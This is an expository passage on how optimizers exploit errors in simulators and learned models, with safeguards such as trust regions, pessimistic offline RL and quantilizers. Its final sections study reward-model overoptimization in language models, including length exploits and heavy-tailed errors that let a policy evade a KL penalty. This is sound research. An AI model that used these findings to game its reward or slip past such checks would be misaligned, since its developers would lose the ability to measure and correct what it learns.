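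*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring more than the difference in success rates between simulation and reality. One proposed measure is how badly the simulator misranks performance. Another compares the robot's movements in simulation and reality, because a policy can succeed in both while moving quite differently. These measures could reveal an exploit that does not lower the success rate.

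### A humanoid on a gym mat

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, describe the limits of randomization mathematically. They write the motion of a simulated robot as

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact(s) = τ_motor + τ_DR(s, p).

The left side contains the simulator's standard terms for inertia, motion-dependent forces, gravity and contact. Here q is the joint positions and s is the full state. On the right, τ_motor is the torque from the motors. Changing the simulator's parameters to p has the same effect on the motion as adding a torque τ_DR, so randomization can cover only the torques that some setting of p can produce.

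For example, a damping parameter produces a torque that depends on how fast a joint moves. If a real joint also behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 250 newton-meters per radian, holding it 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its resting position takes 50 newton-meters. The damping torque on a motionless joint is zero, whatever value the simulator uses for the damping parameter.

Cha and colleagues replace most of the randomized parameters with random torques. At the start of each training episode, they give a small neural network random weights, which are never trained. The network takes in the robot's state and outputs extra torques of up to 50 newton-meters per joint, along with forces on the body. This gives each episode different, arbitrary dynamics, and the policy has to keep the robot walking under all of them. Half the simulated robots train without these disturbances so that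 the policy also learns a proper gait.

They compared this method with ordinary domain randomization and with an older method that applies random forces unrelated to the robot's state. All the policies were for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The reward penalized energy use, hard impacts and jerky movements, partly to help the policies transfer. Scoring these extra features rules out some of the movements most likely to fail on hardware.

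One test added springs to the joints, which none of the policies had met in training. This test took place entirely in simulation. The robot was supposed to walk at 0.8 m/s, and its average speeds were:

| Training method | Normal joints | Maximum damping and friction | Springs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
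| State-dependent torques | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

Only the new method still walked at a useful speed with springs. But the baseline was weak, since the domain-randomized policies reached only 0.42 m/s with normal joints, about half the target speed. The springs slowed the new method by 0.47 m/s, slightly more than the baseline's full speed, so much of the new method's advantage came from walking faster to begin with.

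The real robot walked successfully on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor using policies from all three methods, with similar accuracy for each. The real joints surely differed from every simulated version, which suggests that randomization doesn't have to reproduce every real torque exactly.

The methods performed differently on a gym mat 6 cm thick, where the robot was supposed to walk at 0.4 m/s. Every policy trained with domain randomization fell. Some policies trained with random forces crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly off course. All the policies trained with state-dependent torques stayed upright. Cha and colleagues point out that developers often can't change the softness of contacts during training, so soft ground is a realistic example of an effect missing from every simulator in the set.

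The falls don't establish that the randomized policies exploited hard ground. A soft mat makes balancing harder for any controller, and a policy can fail there because it wasn't trained on one. To show exploitation, researchers would need evidence that the search had favored gaits that depend on a firm floor over others that scored almost as well. They could save several gaits with similar scores during training and compare them on the mat.

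Random torques change how the robot moves but not what it senses, and the new method did not randomize sensor errors. A policy trained this way could still depend on sensors being more accurate in simulation than on the robot, as the Khepera controllers that evolved without noise did.

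## How trust regions, pessimism and uncertainty penalties work

Domain randomization still lets the search settle wherever the scores are highest. A designer can instead keep the search close to candidates she already knows, or lower the scores of candidates that the model may be wrong about. She doesn't have to list the exploits in advance, but she does need something else she can rely on, such as real tests, an accurate measure of uncertainty or a safe starting policy.

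### Trust regions

A *trust region* is a neighborhood of known candidates that the optimizer may not leave until a check of the model has succeeded. Mathematicians developed the idea for simple quadratic models. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models in Optimization* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) extended it to the approximate models that engineers use.

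The engineer has an accurate but slow calculation f and a fast approximation a. Starting from a design x, with a radius Δ, the method repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the fast model so that it matches f at x in both value and slope.
2. Find the step s, no longer than Δ, that most improves the fast model's score.
3. Calculate f(x + s) and compare the actual gain with the predicted gain:

   r = [f(x + s) − f(x)] / [a(x + s) − f(x)].

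4. Move to x + s if f has improved. Otherwise stay at x.
5. Shrink the radius if r is below about 0.1, and enlarge it if r is above about 0.75. In between, set it to the length of the step just tried.

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 10, its true value is 4x − x², and the fast model is a straight line. At x = 0 the true value is 0 and rises by 4 per unit, so the line is 4x. An unrestricted optimizer would go straight to x = 10, where the line predicts a value of 40 and the true value is −60. With a radius of 1, the search goes as follows:

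| Current x | True value | Straight-line model | Next x | Predicted gain | Actual gain | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4x | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 2(x − 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 (flat) | stop | – | – | – |

Two steps reach the true maximum at x = 2, even though a straight line is a very poor model of the whole range.

If the first radius had been 10, the check at x = 10 would have revealed the loss, and the optimizer would have stayed at 0 and tried a shorter step. This only wastes one calculation when the candidate is a design on a computer, but it would do harm if checking the candidate meant sending a robot over a ledge.

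The first step of the method can be done with a simple scaling factor. If the fast model gives a strength of 20 kg at x and the accurate one gives 16 kg, the engineer can multiply the fast model's results by 0.8 and let that factor change gradually as the design moves away from x. Alexandrov and colleagues suggest that poor predictions could be a signal to switch to a better model instead of shortening the step, and that very good predictions could be a signal to try a faster one.

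Their guarantee covers problems without constraints. It requires that the true score is smooth and has an upper limit, that the curvature of the fast model stays within fixed bounds, and that each proposed step achieves a reasonable share of the improvement available nearby. Then, from any starting point,

lim inf ‖∇f(xₖ)‖ = 0 as k → ∞,

where ∇f(xₖ) is the slope of the true score at the k-th design. In words, the search comes as close as desired to designs where no small change makes a noticeable difference.

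Such a design is usually a local peak, and there may be a higher one elsewhere. A bracket program with a small trust region could keep improving L shapes and never reach the tie if all the shapes in between were worse. The method also needs repeated access to the accurate calculation, including its slope. In engineering, that calculation is often a detailed simulation, so the search can still exploit the simulation's faults.

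### Staying close to a reference policy

AI developers often limit how far training can move a policy π from a reference policy π₀, such as an earlier version of the same system. A common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = average of ln[π(a) / π₀(a)] over actions a drawn from π.

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π favors actions that π₀ rarely takes. Training then maximizes the score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the limit. For a single choice, the best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to

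π₀(a) × e^(score(a)/β).

Suppose the reference policy does the intended task 99 percent of the time and uses an exploit 1 percent of the time, and β is 1. If the exploit scores 2 points more than the intended task, its probability rises to about 7 percent. If it scores 9 points more, its probability rises to about 99 percent. A large enough error in the score can therefore overcome the penalty.

Like a trust region, a limit on the divergence between two policies keeps the search near something familiar. The divergence can be calculated from the policies alone, without the real measurement that a trust region requires after every step. This takes much less work, but the limit doesn't tighten when the predicted gains fail to appear.

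A small KL divergence from the reference policy limits what can go wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02, for example, allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. The bound is reassuring only if the reference policy is safe, and it restricts improvements as much as exploits.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, discourages large changes from the policy at the previous update. Because that comparison point moves with each update, many small changes can add up to a large one. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) applies PPO inside a learned model, with no real measurements between updates. It therefore adds a separate penalty for transitions where the model's predictions are uncertain.

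### Ranking by a low estimate

An *uncertainty penalty* is a deduction from the predicted score that grows with the model's estimated error. *Pessimism* ranks candidates by the resulting low estimate:

low estimate = estimate − λ × uncertainty,

where λ is the penalty weight.

Suppose the shelf designer also needs a glue and has a model that predicts how much weight a glued joint will hold. It predicts 10 ± 6 kg for glue A and 7 ± 1 kg for glue B. With a penalty weight of 1, the low estimates are 4 kg for A and 6 kg for B, so she chooses B. She gives up 3 kg of expected strength to avoid a glue that might hold only 4 kg. With a penalty weight below 0.6, she would choose A.

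*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzes when this rule works well. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed set of records, such as health records, without trying anything new. An action that appears only a few times in the records can look good by chance, which is a version of the optimizer's curse.

For example, suppose one treatment is worth 0.5 points and doctors have tried it 10,000 times, while 100 others are worth nothing and doctors have tried each of them once. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the good treatment will be very close to 0.5, but the highest estimate among the useless ones will average about 2.5. A program that picks the highest estimate will nearly always choose a useless treatment. Deducting three standard errors from each estimate lowers the good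 treatment's to about 0.47 and the highest among the useless ones to about −0.5 on average, so the program chooses correctly about 97 percent of the time. A program that searches more options needs a larger penalty. With a million useless treatments, it would have to deduct about five standard errors to be as reliable.

The guarantee for a single choice has a short proof. Let μ(a) be the true value of option a, μ̂(a) its estimate and Γ(a) a limit on the error, so that |μ̂(a) − μ(a)| ≤ Γ(a) for every option. Let a* be the best option and â the one with the highest low estimate, μ̂ − Γ. Then

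μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The first and last steps use the error limit, and the middle one holds because â has the highest low estimate. The loss is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), twice the uncertainty about the best option. This holds however many poor options there are and however uncertain their estimates, as long as the error limits hold for all of them. If the ranges for the two glues are strict limits, the worst case is that A holds 16 kg and B only 6 kg. Choosing B then loses 10 kg, which is within the limit of 12 kg.

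For a task with H steps, Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backward from the last step. It estimates each action's value as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts the error limit for that step and situation, and picks the action with the highest result. The loss is then at most

2 × Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

the sum over all the steps of the average error limit along the path that the best policy π* would take in the real environment. Pessimism is efficient in this sense when the records cover what the best policy would do, however badly they cover everything else. The proof requires the data to come from the same environment that the policy will face, and the error limits to hold everywhere at once with high probability.

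Finding valid error limits is the difficult part. Jin and colleagues construct them for environments in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. If φ is the list of features for a situation and an action, the penalty is

Γₕ = β × √(φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ),

where β is now a scaling constant and the matrix Λₕ summarizes how often each combination of features occurs in the records. The penalty is small for actions that resemble many recorded ones. It is the same formula that other algorithms add to the score to encourage exploration, with the sign reversed.

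In this setting, if the records cover the best policy's path well enough, the upper bound on the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes make the bound about ten times smaller. Jin and colleagues also prove that, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps, no other method can do much better in the worst case.

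### Penalties inside a learned model

A program can also use the records to learn a model of the environment and then train a policy inside that model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, do this with a penalized reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) is the estimated error of the model for action a in state s. Earlier methods often held the policy close to the one that had produced the records. Yu and colleagues wanted to let it leave familiar territory when the expected gain was worth the risk.

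Their guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error in every state and for every action, and λ to be large enough to convert that error into lost reward. A policy's penalized score in the model is then never higher than its real score. The learned policy π̂ also satisfies

J_real(π̂) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π,

where ε(π) is the total uncertainty that policy π meets inside the model, with later steps counting for less. The policy that produced the records mostly meets familiar situations, so its ε should be small, and π̂ should do about as well or better.

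The theoretical penalty weight can be very large. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and u measures error as total variation distance, a weight of γ/(1 − γ) is enough. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 99, so an error of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. As with the safe horizon described earlier, looking further ahead leaves less room for model error.

In the practical version of MOPO, the user chooses λ. The program trains several neural networks, each predicting the next state and a standard deviation, and uses the largest standard deviation as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, so the proof covers only the idealized algorithm.

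This measure also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes uncertainty due to limited data from randomness in the environment. If several models are each trained on thousands of tosses of a fair coin, they will all predict a 50 percent chance of heads, although none can predict the next toss. Disagreement between models measures only the uncertainty due to limited data. The spread that each model predicts can also include the randomness, so MOPO's penalty may discourage a gamble even when the model predicts its odds accurately.

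*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It classes a state-action pair as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise. In the practical version, the program trains four networks and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. Inside the model, an unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where every step brings a large negative reward.

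If the model has the right starting states and the program finds the best policy inside the pessimistic model, the loss compared with the best real policy is at most

4γRα / (1 − γ)² + [2R / (1 − γ)] × E[γ^T],

where R is the largest possible size of a reward and T is the first step at which the best real policy would meet an unknown pair. More data can shrink the first term. The second depends on how soon the best policy leaves familiar territory. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total scores can differ by at most 200 points. The second term is about 181 points if the best policy meets an unknown pair after 10 steps, but only about 1.3 points if it takes 500 steps. Kidambi and colleagues prove that any method limited to the same records must suffer a similar loss in the worst case.

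MOPO and MOReL can lead to different choices when only a few steps of a good route are unfamiliar. Suppose a robot can earn 20 points on a familiar route or 30 on a shortcut with two unfamiliar steps, each with an uncertainty of 1. Under MOPO with a penalty weight of 3, the shortcut scores 24 points, so the robot takes it. With a weight of 6, the shortcut scores 18, so the robot stays on the familiar route. Under MOReL, the robot avoids the shortcut if the two steps count as unknown.

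*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent method, which ends a simulated run with a reward of zero when the run reaches an unfamiliar region. This deters a policy only if it would otherwise have earned a positive reward. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, the policy could benefit from entering an unfamiliar region to end the run early.

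*Conservative value estimates* apply pessimism without a model of the environment. The program learns directly from the records how much total reward each action leads to. An overestimate for one rarely recorded action also raises the values of the actions that lead to it. Some methods, including one that Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, counter this by lowering the learned values of actions that the records barely cover. If the resulting estimates are all at or below the true values, a policy can't do worse than its estimated value.

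All these methods give up improvements that the data can't support, and some also give up improvements that the data does support. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the records include expert behavior.

### A variable missing from the model

Suppose the designer considers a third glue, C, which the model predicts will hold 12 ± 1 kg. Its low estimate is 11 kg, so it beats both A and B. But C softens in damp air and would hold only 2 kg in a bathroom. The designer tested all her samples in a dry workshop, and humidity isn't one of the model's inputs.

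| Glue | Prediction | Low estimate with λ = 1 | Actual strength in a bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ± 6 kg | 4 kg | 9 kg |
| B | 7 ± 1 kg | 6 kg | 7 kg |
| C | 12 ± 1 kg | 11 kg | 2 kg |

Increasing the penalty weight doesn't help, because B and C have the same stated uncertainty, so C stays 5 kg ahead at any weight. More tests in the same workshop would make matters worse by narrowing the prediction for C to, say, 12 ± 0.1 kg. Training several models wouldn't expose the problem either, since they would all learn from the same dry samples and agree.

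The central limit of uncertainty penalties is that they cover only the uncertainty the model represents. The proofs remain correct, but their assumption fails here because the stated error for C is 1 kg and the real error is 10 kg. The designer would have a better chance of catching the mistake if she had recorded the humidity, even if every reading was low. Several models could then disagree about high humidity, which would raise the penalty for using C in a bathroom. A trust region would catch the mistake if its real checks took place in a bathroom rather than in the workshop.

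### Quantilizers

Quantilizers don't need an estimate of the model's error. Jessica Taylor proposed them as an alternative to agents that maximize their expected score, in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015). The abstract gives the example of an agent that is supposed to make money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash, which its objective doesn't count.

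The designer first chooses a distribution of plans that she trusts, such as the plans that people would normally make. The quantilizer then draws from the top-scoring fraction q of these plans, keeping their relative probabilities. For any cost c that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought to measure,

average cost of the quantilizer's plans ≤ (average cost of the trusted plans) / q.

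A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of plans can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If one in 10,000 ordinary plans leads to disaster, drawing from the top 10 percent carries a risk of at most one in 1,000, and drawing from the top 1 percent at most one in 100. The risk reaches these limits only if all the disastrous plans score high enough to fall in the top fraction. A quantilizer also has the highest average score of any method that obeys the same cap on every plan, because it raises the probability of the best plans to the cap and never picks the rest.

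The cap holds no matter how high an exploit scores. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, an exploit's probability rose from 1 percent to about 99 percent because it scored 9 points more than the intended task. A quantilizer with q = 10 percent could not have raised that probability above 10 percent.

A simple approximation is to draw n plans from the trusted distribution and keep the one with the highest score. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its probability rises by a factor of at most n. Drawing 10 plans caps the increase at a factor of 10, the same as setting q = 10 percent.

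This protection also keeps rare good plans rare. If human designers would propose the tie bracket once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent would choose it at most once in 10,000. The risk adds up over repeated decisions, so a limit of one in 1,000 per decision guarantees nothing over 1,000 decisions. Someone also has to supply the trusted distribution, since drawing uniformly from all 2^1,200,000 possible brackets would produce little except scattered cubes. The wiki page *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

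### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the missing variable by giving an idealized agent an enormous collection of world-models, each with a probability. The agent updates these probabilities as it observes the results of actions. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95 percent, and follows the policy whose worst-case score across those models is highest.

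Such an agent would have little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent estimates how well the mentor would do by sampling one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It hands the decision to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case score is zero.

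Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a type of accident that the designers couldn't describe. An imaginary world could be exactly like the real one, except that all rewards drop to zero forever once E happens. Until E happens, the two worlds produce the same observations, so no evidence can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent will probably keep considering the imaginary world. Causing E then has a worst-case score of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

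In symbols, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the imaginary world. If w is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999, and β = 0.95 guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period in which the mentor makes the decisions could raise the relevant probabilities.

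In the glue example, the collection would include worlds in which C fails in damp air, even though nobody had listed humidity as a risk. The proof requires the collection to contain both the real world and a version of it in which E ends all reward.

The agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads is worth 1 point, tails is worth half a point and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes. The safety result applies to welcome events as well as accidents, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first use of a valuable new method to its mentor.

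The biggest drawback is the amount of computation required. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only when its collection of world-models is very simple. A collection that simple may leave out humidity again.

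## Experiments with optimizers running against learned models

The guarantees for penalties and pessimism depend on error limits that nobody can verify for a neural network. Researchers can instead run a search against a learned model and track whether the model's scores for the results diverge from the true scores. To make this practical, they usually take the true scores from another program, such as a game, a physics simulator or a much larger model.

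### A learned copy of Doom

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

The networks learned from recordings of random play. One compressed each frame of video into a short list of numbers. Another predicted the next list from the player's action, as well as whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then adjusted a small controller entirely inside this predicted game.

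In some games simulated by the learned model, early controllers moved in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. These movements did not work in the real game. The controller also received the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Dharna and colleagues write that an agent in a learned world "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

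The remedy was to make the learned game more random. The network gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how freely the game draws the less likely ones. These are the average scores of controllers trained at five temperatures:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
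| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game. The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than that, although they scored close to the maximum in the learned game. The controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the learned one. Raising the temperature to 1.30 lowered the real score by about a third. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the same work, explains that too much randomness makes the learned game too hard to learn from.

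The objective was the same in every row, so the differences come from the model, but not all of them are exploitation. According to *World Models*, the monsters never shoot at a temperature of 0.1, whatever the player does, so any controller would get a high score through ordinary inaccuracy in the model. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the controller's own movements caused them.

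Scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so 1.15 could be identified as the best setting only by testing in the real game.

### One model or twenty

The Doom networks learned only from random play. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, kept training their model as the policy improved. In each round, they ran a robot in a physics simulator for about 3,000 steps, trained a neural network on all the data so far to predict the robot's movements, and trained the policy on the network's predictions. For most of the six robots, the score was forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and the true score came from the physics simulator.

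When Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy for a swimming robot using a single network as the learned model, the predicted score rose during each round of policy training, but the true score was falling by the end of the round. They attribute this to the policy's tendency to move into states that the data barely covered. Checking progress on held-back starting positions, the usual precaution against overfitting, was not enough because the same network made the predictions for those positions, with the same mistakes.

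"Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization" replaced the single network with an ensemble of networks trained on the same data, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. At each simulated step, the program picked one network at random to predict what would happen next. Policy training stopped once fewer than 70 percent of the networks predicted an improvement.

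Performance kept improving as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20. The gain was largest for robots with more complicated movements, such as the half-cheetah and the four-legged ant. The full method performed as well as the best methods that learn without a model, with about a hundredth of the data.

How the program combined the predictions also mattered. When it used the average or the median of five networks, the half-cheetah's true performance still fell in later rounds. An average of five networks behaves like one slightly better network, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. If the program switches at random between networks, the policy has no single fixed set of errors to exploit, much as with domain randomization in simulators.

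One test also showed a drawback of caution. The researchers stopped policy training according to the true score, which a developer would normally not have. This did worse than using the ensemble because the policy explored too little, which left the next network with poorer data to learn from. In this setup, a policy that fails in the physics simulator at least produces data that correct the model.

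MOPO and MOReL, the two penalty methods described earlier, get no such corrections because they learn from fixed records. In 2020, Yu and colleagues (MOPO) and Kidambi and colleagues (MOReL) reported that their methods generally matched or beat earlier ones on standard tests with simulated robots. A penalty can raise scores just by keeping the policy near the data, so good scores don't establish that the penalty was largest where the model was most wrong.

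### Proposing designs from a fixed set of records

The same difficulty arises when a program has to propose a new design from past results without testing anything along the way. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) assembles eight such tasks. One is to choose the size and position of an ant robot's limbs, described by 60 numbers, so that it runs fast. Another is to set the 5,126 weights of a hopping robot's controller from only 3,200 examples.

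The best designs usually lie at the edge of the records or beyond, so the program has to go far enough to improve on them, but not so far that the model's predictions become useless.

The quality of the "truth" varies by task. For the robots it is a physics simulation, and for short DNA sequences it is a complete set of laboratory measurements. For superconducting materials it is another learned model, so a design that exploits an error shared by both models would count as a success.

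In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested a pessimistic method on seven tasks. The method trains one network to predict scores and, during training, repeatedly runs a 50-step search against it. Training lowers the predictions for designs the search finds and raises them for recorded designs. The final search also runs for 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

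For comparison, they ran ordinary searches against a single network and against an ensemble, using either the average of the ensemble's predictions or the lowest one. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its result was the true score of the best of them, averaged over eight runs. The table gives five of the tasks, with scores on each task's own scale:

| Task | Best recorded design | Single network | Ensemble average | Ensemble minimum |
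|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.479 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.889 |
| Hopping controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 1.391 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.506 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.984 |

On the ant task, the search against a single network produced a worse robot than the best one in the records. Using the ensemble's lowest prediction closed about two-thirds of that gap, but the new robot was still worse than the recorded one. On the DNA task, the search came close to the best possible score even without this protection. All five objectives are single numbers, so the amount of exploitation must depend on something else, such as the size of the search space and how well the records cover it.

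The conservative model averaged a normalized score of 0.985 across all seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for the ensemble average, 0.829 for the ensemble minimum and 0.750 for the single network. It was the only method to beat the best recorded design on every task. When the researchers varied the number of search steps, its true scores also dropped less than the single network's. On the DNA task, it scored 0.945, below the single network's 0.977. Being conservative could have lowered its score slightly, but scores varied by about that much from run to run.

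Scoring only the best of 128 designs makes every method look better than it is. A program that proposed 127 failures and one excellent design would get an excellent score, which is fair only if somebody can afford to build all 128.

### Reward models

Developers train many language models to give answers that score highly under a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly for this score.

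Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it choose the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its choices. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

They applied pressure in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the result had moved from the original model as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence described earlier. The gold score, which starts at zero, followed these curves:

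best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Their values depend on both the proxy and the optimization method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the true score is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1.

For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the true score is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. The proxy score rises throughout.

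The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Language models optimized against larger proxies reached higher true scores and lost less from further optimization. More training data for the proxies also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model being optimized made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly identical. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

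The optimizer's curse alone does not explain the fall in the true score. Gao and colleagues point out that random errors like those in the bracket example would slow the rise in the true score without reversing it. They attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

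Over-optimization also occurs when a language model is trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the truth. Correcting the objective for length changed the balance between divergence and quality, but it did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse. Penalizing one known exploit left others available, as in Yudkowsky's example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

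### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain from optimization is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

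where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Extra search helps until K reaches the logarithm, and after that only more data can raise the limit.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and used the proxy to choose among them. They then recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n.

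The peak true score rose nearly linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation. A formula based on ln M explained 99.0 percent, and the two were statistically indistinguishable. Formulas based on √M and M explained only 80 and 57 percent. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences, though the fit was slightly looser.

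The benefit of more data therefore grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(ln M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6, or about 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence budget in line with ln(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify raising K by 2.3, which in best-of-n sampling means comparing about ten times as many answers. A smaller budget gives up improvements that the data could support, and a larger one risks over-optimization. The peaks in their experiment are a best case because they were found using the gold scores, whereas a developer would have only the proxy.

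### What a divergence penalty recovers

Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. At any given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the true one. It stopped the model at a shorter distance, as ending the training early would have done. A penalty of the right strength can therefore keep a model near its peak true score, but in this experiment it didn't raise that peak. The researchers caution that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

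A KL penalty can also fail completely. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed this in 2024 for proxies whose errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. To see why, suppose a reward model overrates some answers that are actually no better than average. A policy's average score rises by about one point if a tenth of its answers are overrated by 10 points, or if a hundredth of them are overrated by 100 points.

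The table compares the divergence each option requires. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. With the heavy-tailed errors, an answer is overrated by more than t points with probability 1/t³.

| Overrated by at least | How often the policy gives such answers | KL, normal errors | KL, heavy-tailed errors | Chi-squared, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 5.0 | 0.37 | 10 |
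| 100 points | 1% | 50 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 points | 0.1% | 500 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

When errors are normally distributed, the more extreme answers are so rare to begin with that favoring them requires a very large divergence. The required divergence shrinks toward zero if the errors are heavy-tailed, so a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no penalty while the true quality of its answers stays the same.

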